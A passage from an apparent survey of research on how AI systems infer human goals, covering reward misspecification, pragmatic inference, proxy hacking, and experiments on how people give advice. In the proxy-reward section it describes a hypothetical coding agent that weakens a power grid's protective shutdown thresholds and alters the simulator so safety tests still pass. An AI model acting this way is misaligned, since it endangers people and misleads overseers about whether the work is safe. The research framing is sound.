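The ambiguity can matter a great deal in a new environment. If the chance of reaching room A drops from 50% to 49%, the first reward function still gives the action an average of 1, but the second gives it 0.49 · 101 − 0.51 · 99 = −1. Skalse and Abate proved that any change in the transition probabilities, however small, leaves some candidate reward functions as far apart as their measure allows. The same holds for a change in the discount factor if actions affect what happens next, which they don't in the flight and mushroom bandits.

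Errors in the human model cause similar trouble. Skalse and Abate asked which errors still let the robot recover the correct ranking of policies. For the noisy chooser, only an error in the value of β does. If the robot only needs to recover the best policies, it can tolerate any human who takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. But an arbitrarily small error about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the inferred reward at least halfway along their scale of error, where it is almost unrelated to the true reward. In the room above, a robot that wrongly uses a discount of 0.95 values the detour at 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, and multiplying Φ by 1,000 makes that −500.

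These are worst-case results, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an inference will fail. One of them shows that small errors in the observed behaviour itself can also lead to a completely wrong reward. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent to everything and so choose almost at random, whatever their slight preferences. Such people are probably rare.

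Limiting the candidate goals, for example to weighted sums of a few features, rules out many of the strange alternatives, but it may also rule out the true goal. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that even a robot that tracks its uncertainty fails in that case, because it assumes that one of its hypotheses is right.

### The inference ceiling

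A robot with a correct human model and a short list of possible goals can still fail to learn the goal in time. Lazarski and Fisac show this with a block-building game that starts with two blocks already stacked. The goal is either shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The human adds a block, then the robot sees it and adds the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each wrong block loses 1.

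Suppose the robot expects the human to act as if alone and to make no mistakes. If she wants A, her only good move is to the side. If she wants B, both moves are equally good, so the robot expects her to choose each half the time. More generally, let k be the number of best actions for the true goal and m the number for the rival goal, and suppose that every best action for the true goal is also a best action for the rival. The chance of seeing a particular shared action is then 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. With prior beliefs b and b′, Bayes' rule gives:

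posterior = (b/k) / (b/k + b′/m) = m·b / (m·b + k·b′)

This ceiling is always below 1, and assuming a more rational human can't raise it, because the formula already describes the limit of perfect rationality. Suppose the robot starts with b = 0.2 for A and b′ = 0.8 for B, with k = 1 and m = 2. After the human places a block at the side, its belief in A is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3. It still assigns B the higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B, puts its own at the side and also completes B. Neither move gets her shape A, and the same is true whenever the robot's prior belief in A is below 1/3, the point at which the ceiling equals one half.

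### Acting to inform

The ceiling goes away if the human chooses her move with the robot's reaction in mind, and the robot expects this. Lazarski and Fisac build up the reasoning in the same order as the cookie example: a literal robot, a human who anticipates it, and a pragmatic robot that anticipates her. The literal robot has to be slightly noisy, picking each response with probability proportional to exp(β · expected reward). With β = 1 and the prior above, it responds to a side block with another side block 34% of the time. It responds to a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The human's expected points are then:

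| Shape she wants | She adds at the side | She adds on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Both moves were equally good for a person who wanted B and was acting alone, but now placing the block on top is better. A pragmatic robot can therefore infer that someone who wanted B would have placed it on top, so a block on the side means the person wants A. If the person reliably makes the better move, the robot's belief in A rises to 1 for any prior above 0.

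How much the robot can infer depends on how reliably the human chooses higher-value options. If we keep the values in the table and let the human choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β_H · value), a side block raises the pragmatic robot's belief in A to only 31% when β_H = 1, but to 53% when β_H = 3 and 95% when β_H = 10.

Lazarski and Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning solves the whole game, including all later steps, when the game is "action-separable". In such a game, every goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares, and the pair can signal and still earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof applies in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. Computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human and robot actions. The paperclip game is not action-separable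 because the human loses 0.02 in reward by signalling.

### If the human is not teaching

In the block game, a pragmatic robot does badly with someone who simply builds. A person who wants B and acts as if alone will place her block at the side half the time, and the robot will take this as a request for A. If people want A in 20% of games and B in the rest, the right shape results this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
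|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Human acts to inform | 80% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this ordering is general. In any game where both players receive the same payoff, a pragmatic robot paired with a literal human never does better than a literal robot paired with a teaching human. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff, with 0 for literal and 1 for teaching or pragmatic:

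U(1, 1) ≥ U(1, 0) ≥ U(0, 0) ≥ U(0, 1)

The proof has one step for each inequality. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching human, so replacing it with a literal one can't help. By assumption, the teaching human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help either. The proof requires the robot to respond optimally to its model of the human, but the human only has to do no worse when she starts to teach.

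They then tested both robots on demonstrations from sixty people in a small grid world. Each of three tile colours could be safe or take away 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for their own points, while others, the teachers, knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with the ordinary players than the literal robot did with the teachers. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the teachers, but this difference was not statistically significant.

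One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach follows the teaching model. It fit only 70.0% of the teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, mixing in literal behaviour at this rate lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, too small a drop to explain the result. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot performs better when they do.

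A more accurate model of behaviour did not help either, and they show with a small example that it can even hurt. The example compares two models of the same nine observations, one of which makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as the other does. Yet when Bayes' rule is used to infer the hidden causes, the true ones get a joint probability of 12.5% under the more accurate model and 14.8% under the other. A model can predict behaviour well by getting its frequencies right, but inferring a goal depends on how those frequencies differ between goals.

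Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to human cues whether or not its human model is accurate, which gives the person more control over the outcome. The block game supports this, since anyone who knows the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but nobody can get shape A from the literal one. The reply does not change the 60% in the table. It seems strongest for an assistant that someone uses often enough to learn its conventions, and weakest for a new user's first request. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so we don't yet know whether people would learn such conventions.

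### Learning the game by playing it

Perhaps the two players can learn to coordinate without starting from a correct human model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game repeated for T rounds, with finite sets of goals and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The goal may change from round to round, but the sequence of goals must be set in advance and can't depend on how play has gone. The assistant sees the reward after each round. They measure success by "assistance regret":

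regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

They give algorithms for both players that run in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the game. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round from 63% of the best possible reward shrinks towards zero. If the players start with a shared code that maps sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it.

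No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% with regret that grows more slowly than T, unless RP = NP. That would mean randomized algorithms could quickly solve a huge class of problems that researchers believe to be hard. Even a small problem with ten goals and four actions for each player has 4¹⁴ possible policy pairs, or about 268 million.

These guarantees need no model of the human because they require her to run a learning algorithm that plans for both players and changes its plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Ordinary users don't do this, so the result is better evidence that coordination is possible in principle than that an assistant could achieve it alone.

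### Optimizing a fixed proxy

Many systems do not use the game. Their designers choose a proxy reward, by hand or from preference data, and the agent optimizes it. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues called a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. They proved two theorems about this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates both and corrects the second.

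The first theorem applies when the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust its probabilities freely in every direction. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward is trivial and gives every policy the same score.

A proxy reward can rank every outcome correctly and still favour the worse policy. Suppose three flights have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0, which keeps them in the same order. An agent that always books the second flight gets a true reward of 2, while one that tosses a coin between the first and the third averages 1.5. Under the proxy, always booking the second flight scores only 1 and the coin toss still averages 1.5, so the proxy favours the coin toss.

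The second theorem is more encouraging. It applies when the set of policies is finite and their visit counts (how often each policy visits each state and takes each action) do not all lie on one line. Every true reward then has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. For instance, if the agent must pick one of the three flights, a proxy that scores them 1, 1 and 0 loses the distinction between the first two but never reverses a preference.

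*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't infer much about how much harm will follow from the fact that a reward is hackable, because the definition requires only one bad pair of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower definition from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if optimizing it yields less true reward than the reference policy does.

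In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to optimize it safely. They compare two baselines. One is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world, which is useless but mostly harmless. The other is perfect optimization of an arbitrary reward, which they expect to be disastrous. They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. In their example, a coding agent runs a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

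To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V†, q), where D(V†, q) = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))

Here q is the average true reward from optimizing an arbitrary reward function, plus half its standard deviation. To get p, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and choose the outcome for which this is highest. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy needs a safe alternative for each case. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. For the coding agent, where describing a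 single outcome might take terabytes, Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive.

The theorem assumes that reward depends only on the outcome, that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then optimizes it perfectly. It also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are achievable, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. The result depends heavily on this last condition, under which learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout. In the mushroom world, by contrast, the reward is a weighted sum with 15,625 possible settings, so fewer than 14 bits specify it completely. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of each other. Human preferences presumably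 have more structure than the theorems assume and less than the mushroom world has, and the size of the danger depends heavily on how much.

Marklund and colleagues also proved that a weak proxy can be useful if the agent does not optimize it too hard. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a strength of optimization that together beat the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires a penalty for straying from the agent's starting policies, much as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. It doesn't provide a way to find the right strength.

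They suggest another way to prevent a catastrophe: let the agent keep updating its reward function by asking the designer questions and watching how the designer reacts. This is close to an assistance game, and their main theorems don't cover it because the proxy is no longer fixed in advance. They leave open when such updating would be enough.

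## Experiments with people as speakers

A pragmatic listener can only be as good as its model of the human speaker, so it matters whether people choose their words as the theory assumes. In three experiments from 2020 to 2022, researchers gave participants a reward function, had them advise a partner, and measured how much of the reward function a program could recover from the advice. The programs are now mainly of historical interest, but the records of how people gave advice are still useful.

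### Free-form feedback

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, paired 208 people online as teachers and learners. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field of twenty coloured objects, five in each corner, and collect some of them. This was enough time to reach one corner. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. Colour determined whether a value was positive or negative, and shape determined how far it was from zero. For one teacher, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. After each level, the teacher could type anything into a chat box. Each pair played ten levels, and a higher score for the learner meant a larger bonus.

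The teachers gave evaluative feedback ("Keep it up excellent"), descriptive feedback ("I think Yellow is bad") and imperative feedback ("Top left would have been better"). A classifier found evaluative feedback in 63% of episodes, descriptive in 34% and imperative in only 6%. Teachers mostly started with descriptions and moved on to praise as the learners improved. Imperative feedback was probably rare because it is easier to say which objects are good than to specify the best set to collect.

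To recover a reward function from these messages, Sumers and colleagues used linear regression. A standard program scores the sentiment of each message, which they rescaled to run from −30 to 30. They then assumed that the sentiment reflects the value of whatever the message is about:

sentiment = f · w + noise

Here w contains a weight for each combination of colour and shape, and f represents the combinations the message is about. If the teacher praises or criticizes, f is the share of each combination among the objects the robot has just collected. If the teacher names a corner, f is the share of each combination in that corner. If the teacher describes objects, f covers the ones described. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 25 for every weight, assumes a noise variance of ½, and updates by Bayes' rule.

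For example, "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of 13 and is about blue squares only, so the estimate for blue squares rises from 0 to 13 · 25 / 25.5 = 12.7. Praise is harder to attribute. Suppose the robot collects four pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent" (sentiment 17). Then f is 0.8 for pink squares and 0.2 for yellow circles, and the estimates become 19.4 and 4.9. The yellow circle gets some of the credit even if it lost points, and later feedback has to correct the error.

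The literal learner used only this regression. The pragmatic learner also treated a neutral mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and after every message it lowered its estimates for everything the teacher had not mentioned. These two rules of thumb are much simpler than the recursive reasoning of the Rational Speech Acts framework. The third learner was a small neural network that predicted the weights directly from the message and the objects collected. It averaged the word representations, so it ignored word order.

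Another 148 people then each taught one of these programs live. The researchers also replayed the messages from the original human pairs to each program. The table shows the average score over all ten levels, as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

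The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) when replayed and live play were combined. The neural and literal learners did not differ significantly. The benefit of a live teacher grew over successive levels, presumably because the teacher could respond to the program's own mistakes.

The pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions. In a separate test where the learners received only descriptive messages, drawn from many teachers, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% and the literal one 40.6%. Teachers therefore conveyed a lot by what they left out. But the researchers tuned the strength of the rules to this game, and the second rule could easily reduce accuracy in other settings. For example, if a teacher mostly gives warnings, the rule will still treat "yellow is bad" as a reason to lower the estimate for pink.

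The pragmatic learner's score is close to the human learners' score, but the comparison is rough. Human learners saw their score after each level, which the programs did not. But the humans had to steer the robot in real time, while the programs only chose from the 124 possible sets of objects. The researchers also kept the human pairs in which the learner ignored the teacher or the teacher misunderstood the task. Keeping these pairs seems right for a study of natural feedback, but it makes the human score easier to match.

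### The mushroom guides

None of those three learners models why a teacher would choose one message over another. The mushroom model described earlier does, by assuming that speakers choose the message that will earn their listener the most reward over the horizon. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues tested this model on people, who played guides advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick.

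Of the 119 people recruited, 99 remained after comprehension and attention checks. Each acted as a guide and advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 utterances. The guide could see the patch the tourist was about to visit, and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches alone (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). For each tourist, the guide chose "the most helpful utterance" from drop-down menus with nine instructions and sixteen descriptions. The menus left out descriptions of features worth 0, partly so that describing would not take much more effort than instructing.

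Guides preferred instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist was visiting more than one, though nearly all guides used both. The shift toward descriptions was large between one patch and two, but the further shift between two and four was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

The researchers then gave the 2,772 utterances to several simulated listeners. Future reward is the average value of the mushroom a listener would pick across all 84 possible patches. Picking at random earns 0, and always picking the best earns 1.75. Regret is the total reward a listener misses over 25 picks compared with always picking the best mushroom available. For this measure, the listener hears the utterance and then also learns from its own picks, seeing a noisy reward after each one. Before each pick, it draws one set of weights at random from its current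 beliefs and takes the best mushroom according to those weights (Thompson sampling).

| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A single sentence reduced regret by 16% when the listener took it literally, and by 22% when the listener was given the horizon and reasoned about the speaker. The literal listener does worse partly because it follows instructions too strictly. In 57% of the instructions, the speaker named a mushroom that was not the best of the nine. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them even after inferring that spotted green ones are probably worth more.

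The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more future reward than the one that knew it. The difference is about 0.01 but statistically significant, and Sumers and colleagues attribute it to people not following the theory exactly. For instance, a guide may give a short-sighted instruction to a tourist who has four patches to visit. A listener that knows H = 4 will read too much into this instruction, whereas one that infers the horizon can conclude that the guide was thinking only about the first patch. The listener that knew the horizon had slightly lower regret, however, perhaps because it was less uncertain to begin with.

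Assuming the wrong horizon did less harm here than in the simulations, where it could make a pragmatic listener do worse than a literal one. The listener that always assumed H = 4 earned 0.91, well above the literal listener's 0.79. But about two thirds of the tourists in the experiment had more than one patch to visit, so the assumption was often close to the truth. The simulations paired that listener with speakers who were thinking about a single patch.

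The researchers chose β, the strictness of the assumed speaker, using the same utterances on which they tested the listeners. This doesn't seem to matter much, because the listener that inferred the horizon earned at least 0.85 at every whole-number value of β from 1 to 10.

A more important limitation is that the guides knew how their listeners would behave, because the instructions said that a tourist who could not find the named mushroom would pick one at random. The results therefore show that people can plan their words well for a listener they understand. Someone using a new assistant has to guess how it will interpret a request, and may guess badly.

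### True descriptions

The model also predicts that speakers will exaggerate, for example by saying that spotted is worth +2 when it is really worth +1. The menus offered +2, but the guides almost always chose true descriptions.

This honesty made the pragmatic listener worse at interpreting descriptions, because it expects exaggeration and does not take even a true number at face value. Compared with taking the words literally, reasoning about the speaker raised future reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions, so all of the pragmatic listener's overall advantage came from instructions. From these figures, a listener that reasoned about instructions but took descriptions literally would have earned about 0.98, more than any listener in the table, although such a listener is easy to design after seeing the data.

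The attention checks may have encouraged honesty a little. On eight extra trials, guides had to say whether a given feature was worth −1 or +1, and the researchers excluded anyone who gave the true value fewer than seven times. The truth was also useful on these trials, so a guide who lied only when it helped would have passed. But the checks might have led guides to think their task was to report values correctly.

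Sumers and colleagues conclude that their speaker model is too weak, and that a listener could infer more if the model included a preference for truth. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write such a model as:

U = λ · (listener's expected reward) + (1 − λ) · T

T is 1 if the utterance is true and −1 if it is false, and λ is the weight on helpfulness. Suppose the speaker can choose only between the true "spotted is worth +1", with a present value of 0.77, and the false "spotted is worth +2", with a present value of 0.99. With β = 3, a speaker who cares only about reward tells the truth 34% of the time. If λ is 0.5, the true statement scores 0.885 and the false one −0.005, so the speaker tells the truth 94% of the time. A listener who knows this can interpret "+1" almost literally.

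In two later experiments, however, reported in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers and colleagues found that participants cared about both truth and usefulness, and made a graded trade-off when the two conflicted. In the second experiment, as Liu and colleagues describe it, participants moved a slider between saying a given sentence and staying silent. One sentence was "Red is +1", which is false because red is worth 0, but helps by steering the tourist away from a bad blue mushroom. Participants were more willing to say a false sentence the more helpful it was.

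The two results are compatible. A guide with a full menu can usually find a true sentence that is nearly as useful as the best exaggeration, while the slider offered only the given sentence or silence. Everyday speech contains both situations. People often round the time to the nearest five minutes but give it exactly to someone setting a watch. So an assistant should treat a plain description as probably true, while allowing for approximation where the exact truth would be less helpful.

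### Booking flights in free text

Lin and colleagues let people write their own sentences in a two-player game about booking flights. The customer had a random set of eight weights on flight features, each −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which the assistant could not see. In the first of six rounds, the customer described the best of three flights. In each later round, the assistant saw three new flights and could either book one or ask for another description. The pair gained 25 points for a correct booking, lost 100 for a wrong one and lost 20 each time the assistant asked. Both players could therefore benefit from thinking ahead, and customers had a reason to say things that would still help in later rounds. The resulting data set, FLIGHTPREF, contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

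The speaker model assumes that a customer's words do one of two jobs:

P(u | w, s) = α · P_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w)

P_action is the probability that a customer with weights w would use utterance u to pick out the best flight in the set s. P_reward is the probability that the customer would use u to describe their tastes, whatever flights are available. The researchers called α "nearsightedness" and set it to 0.5. A high α means the customer cares mostly about the current booking, so α plays a similar role to the horizon in the mushroom model. Two neural networks built on BERT, an early language model, supplied the probabilities.

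An invented example shows how the two parts combine. Two travellers want cheap flights, but one also likes JetBlue and the other likes morning flights. They see a cheap JetBlue flight in the morning, a cheap American flight in the evening and an expensive JetBlue flight in the evening. Both would choose the first. Suppose that they can only say "the cheap jetblue flight" or "the cheap morning flight", and that a traveller describing their tastes picks the matching phrase 90% of the time.

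The assistant hears "the cheap jetblue flight". Either phrase would identify the flight, so P_action is 0.5 for both travellers. P_reward is 0.9 for the traveller who likes JetBlue and 0.1 for the other. The mixture gives 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the assistant should be 70% confident that it is talking to the traveller who likes JetBlue.

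In the next round, the options are a cheap evening JetBlue flight and a cheap morning American flight, and the same person asks for "the cheap morning flight". The JetBlue fan would not want this flight, so P_action is 0 and the mixture gives 0.05, compared with 0.95 for the other traveller. The table shows the probability that the person likes JetBlue given each kind of evidence.

| | Words only | Actions only | Both |
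|---|---|---|---|
| After the first request | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| After the second request | 50% | 0% | 11% |

The action evidence is so decisive because the example assumes the assistant always understands which flight the person means. The real program picked the right flight only 74% of the time.

Lin and colleagues tested the model on 91 games. After each round, they used its estimated weights to choose a flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three, and counted how often the choice was best under the true weights. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

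| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Actions only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Words only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Two of the eight weights known exactly | 51.5% |
| Three of the eight weights known exactly | 60.2% |

The combined model did nearly as well as a program that knew three of the weights exactly and nothing about the other five. Adding words to actions improved accuracy by 6.3 points, while adding actions to words improved it by only 1.3, but both differences were statistically significant. Words mattered most at the start of a game, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first. Later, people often repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight provided some information about every feature.

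Customers differed in how much they revealed. The action-only model did much better than the word-only model for a customer who wrote "the cheaper the better", but much worse for one who explained at length which airlines to avoid and why long stopovers are pleasant. A program that knew which model to use in each round would have reached 62.9%. The fixed α of 0.5 weights both models equally in every round, so a request like "the cheap jetblue flight" always counts as half a description of the customer's tastes.

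These accuracies are probably somewhat inflated, because the 91 test games had the highest scores and the players in them had communicated best. Less skilled or less patient customers would presumably be harder to understand.

Later work has mostly moved from purpose-built listeners to large language models. Liu and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 Turbo act as the mushroom guide, and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a flight recommendation task in which the assistant cannot observe the user's preferences.

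### Assigned goals and real ones

All three experiments rely on the researchers having written the reward functions, which let them tell whether a description was true, whether a guide had chosen a useful sentence, and how far an estimate was from the truth. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people choose words when they have a definite goal.

It also removes much of what makes real preferences hard to communicate. The mushroom guides could open a panel showing the exact value of every feature. The instructions for Lin's customers called their preferences "fake", and the random weights made a preference for expensive flights as common as a preference for cheap ones. Nobody in these studies had to work out what they wanted, weigh conflicting wishes, or discover halfway through that they cared about something they had not mentioned.

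Ellis and Huang (2026) studied people's own preferences in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries with real money at stake. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look at their earlier choices while writing it. Afterward, they made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these new choices from either a participant's prompt or their earlier choices. It was right 71% of the time with the prompt and 74% with the earlier choices. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy.

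In FLIGHTPREF, by contrast, words were more informative than actions. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, since Lin's program had to infer the actions from the words, and lotteries are harder to describe than airlines. Still, one would expect this contrast if people find it easier to describe a goal on a screen than a preference of their own. Ellis and Huang also had an AI write prompts in the same setting, and these worked about as well as the choice data. So words could convey the preferences, but many participants had trouble finding the right ones.

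The gap was largest among people whose choices often violated the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the chances of winning either fall by the same proportion. No single utility function can explain both choices if the person is maximizing average utility. An experiment that gives participants a reward function excludes such people by design.

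Results also varied widely between individuals. About half of the participants communicated better through their choices than through their prompt, a quarter communicated better through their prompt, and the rest did equally well with both. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which of the two agents should decide for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than they would have by chance.

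## Tests of whether language models infer the goal

Researchers usually test how well a language model infers a goal by using goals they wrote themselves. In some tests, the model sees a simulated user's choices and must predict the next one. In others, the model acts in a small environment whose reward leaves out part of what the designer wanted.

### Five rounds of flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) adapts the flight game behind FLIGHTPREF but removes the customer's sentences. Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. This gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user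 prefers, which is always the flight with the highest reward. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of three flights without revealing the answers. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

With only 624 possible users, a simple program can do the inference exactly. This "Bayesian assistant" starts by giving every user the same probability. After each choice, it rules out the users who would have chosen differently and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. It averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores highest with those average weights.

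A version with only two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let p be the weight on price and d the weight on duration, which leaves 24 possible users. Each feature runs from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The user sees these flights and picks A:

| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A beats B if 0.1p + 0.7d > 0.8p + 0.3d, which simplifies to d > 1.75p. In the same way, A beats C if d > 0.6p. Only these users satisfy both conditions:

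| Weight on price | Possible weights on duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| −1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 |

Ten possible users remain, so the probability of each rises from 1/24 to 1/10. The chance that the user likes cheap flights rises from 42% to 70%, and so does the chance that the user likes long flights. The average weights are now −0.5 on price and 0.5 on duration.

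Suppose the next three flights are D (price 0.2, duration 0.1), E (0.3 and 0.8) and F (0.9 and 0.4). With the average weights, they score −0.05, 0.25 and −0.25, so the assistant recommends E, which is the best guess it can make from one choice. Seven of the ten remaining users would choose E, but this user is one of the other three and chooses D. All three like cheap flights, and none likes long ones.

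In the full task, the Bayesian assistant is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Language models without special training did much worse:

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
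| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The human results in the table come from 720 participants who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. They improved more than most of the models but also fell far short of the exact calculation.

Qiu and colleagues tried asking Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, to reason step by step, giving it the features as plain numbers, and extending the game to 30 rounds. None of these changes made a real difference. Part of the trouble seems to be in using preferences rather than inferring them. When the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian assistant's own estimate of the user's preferences, it picked the right flight only 38% of the time. When Gemma rated the user's preferences and a separate program chose a flight from those ratings, accuracy was 48%, compared with 37% when Gemma chose for itself.

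The models also start with expectations about travellers. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untuned models often rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption works badly in a simulated population where as many travellers prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, but much better with real people. When 500 people stated their preferences and then chose flights, the untuned models predicted their choices well from the start but did not improve as they saw more of them. An assistant like this would suit typical customers but keep failing those with unusual preferences.

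All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far more capable, so the scores are weak evidence of what a new assistant would do. The scores also cover only inference from choices, and models of about the same age did better at inference from words. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. For a target of 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. The largest models guessed the targets almost as accurately as people did, although their guesses varied less. Adding the explicit reasoning of the Rational Speech Acts framework did not significantly improve their guesses, but it helped them choose clues.

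### Why guesses taught more than answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on recorded games, ten for each of the 624 users. In one version, the recorded assistant was an "oracle" that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, it was the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

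| Model | Untuned | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The two-feature example suggests why the Bayesian assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes. After the user picks A, the evidence favours E, and the Bayesian assistant recommends E every time. The oracle recommends E for seven of the ten possible users and D for the other three, though the conversation so far is identical for all ten. A model trained on the oracle's answers therefore has to fit differences that it cannot predict from the conversation. With enough data, it could still learn that E is the most likely answer, but the signal is noisier. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they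 trained on more examples.

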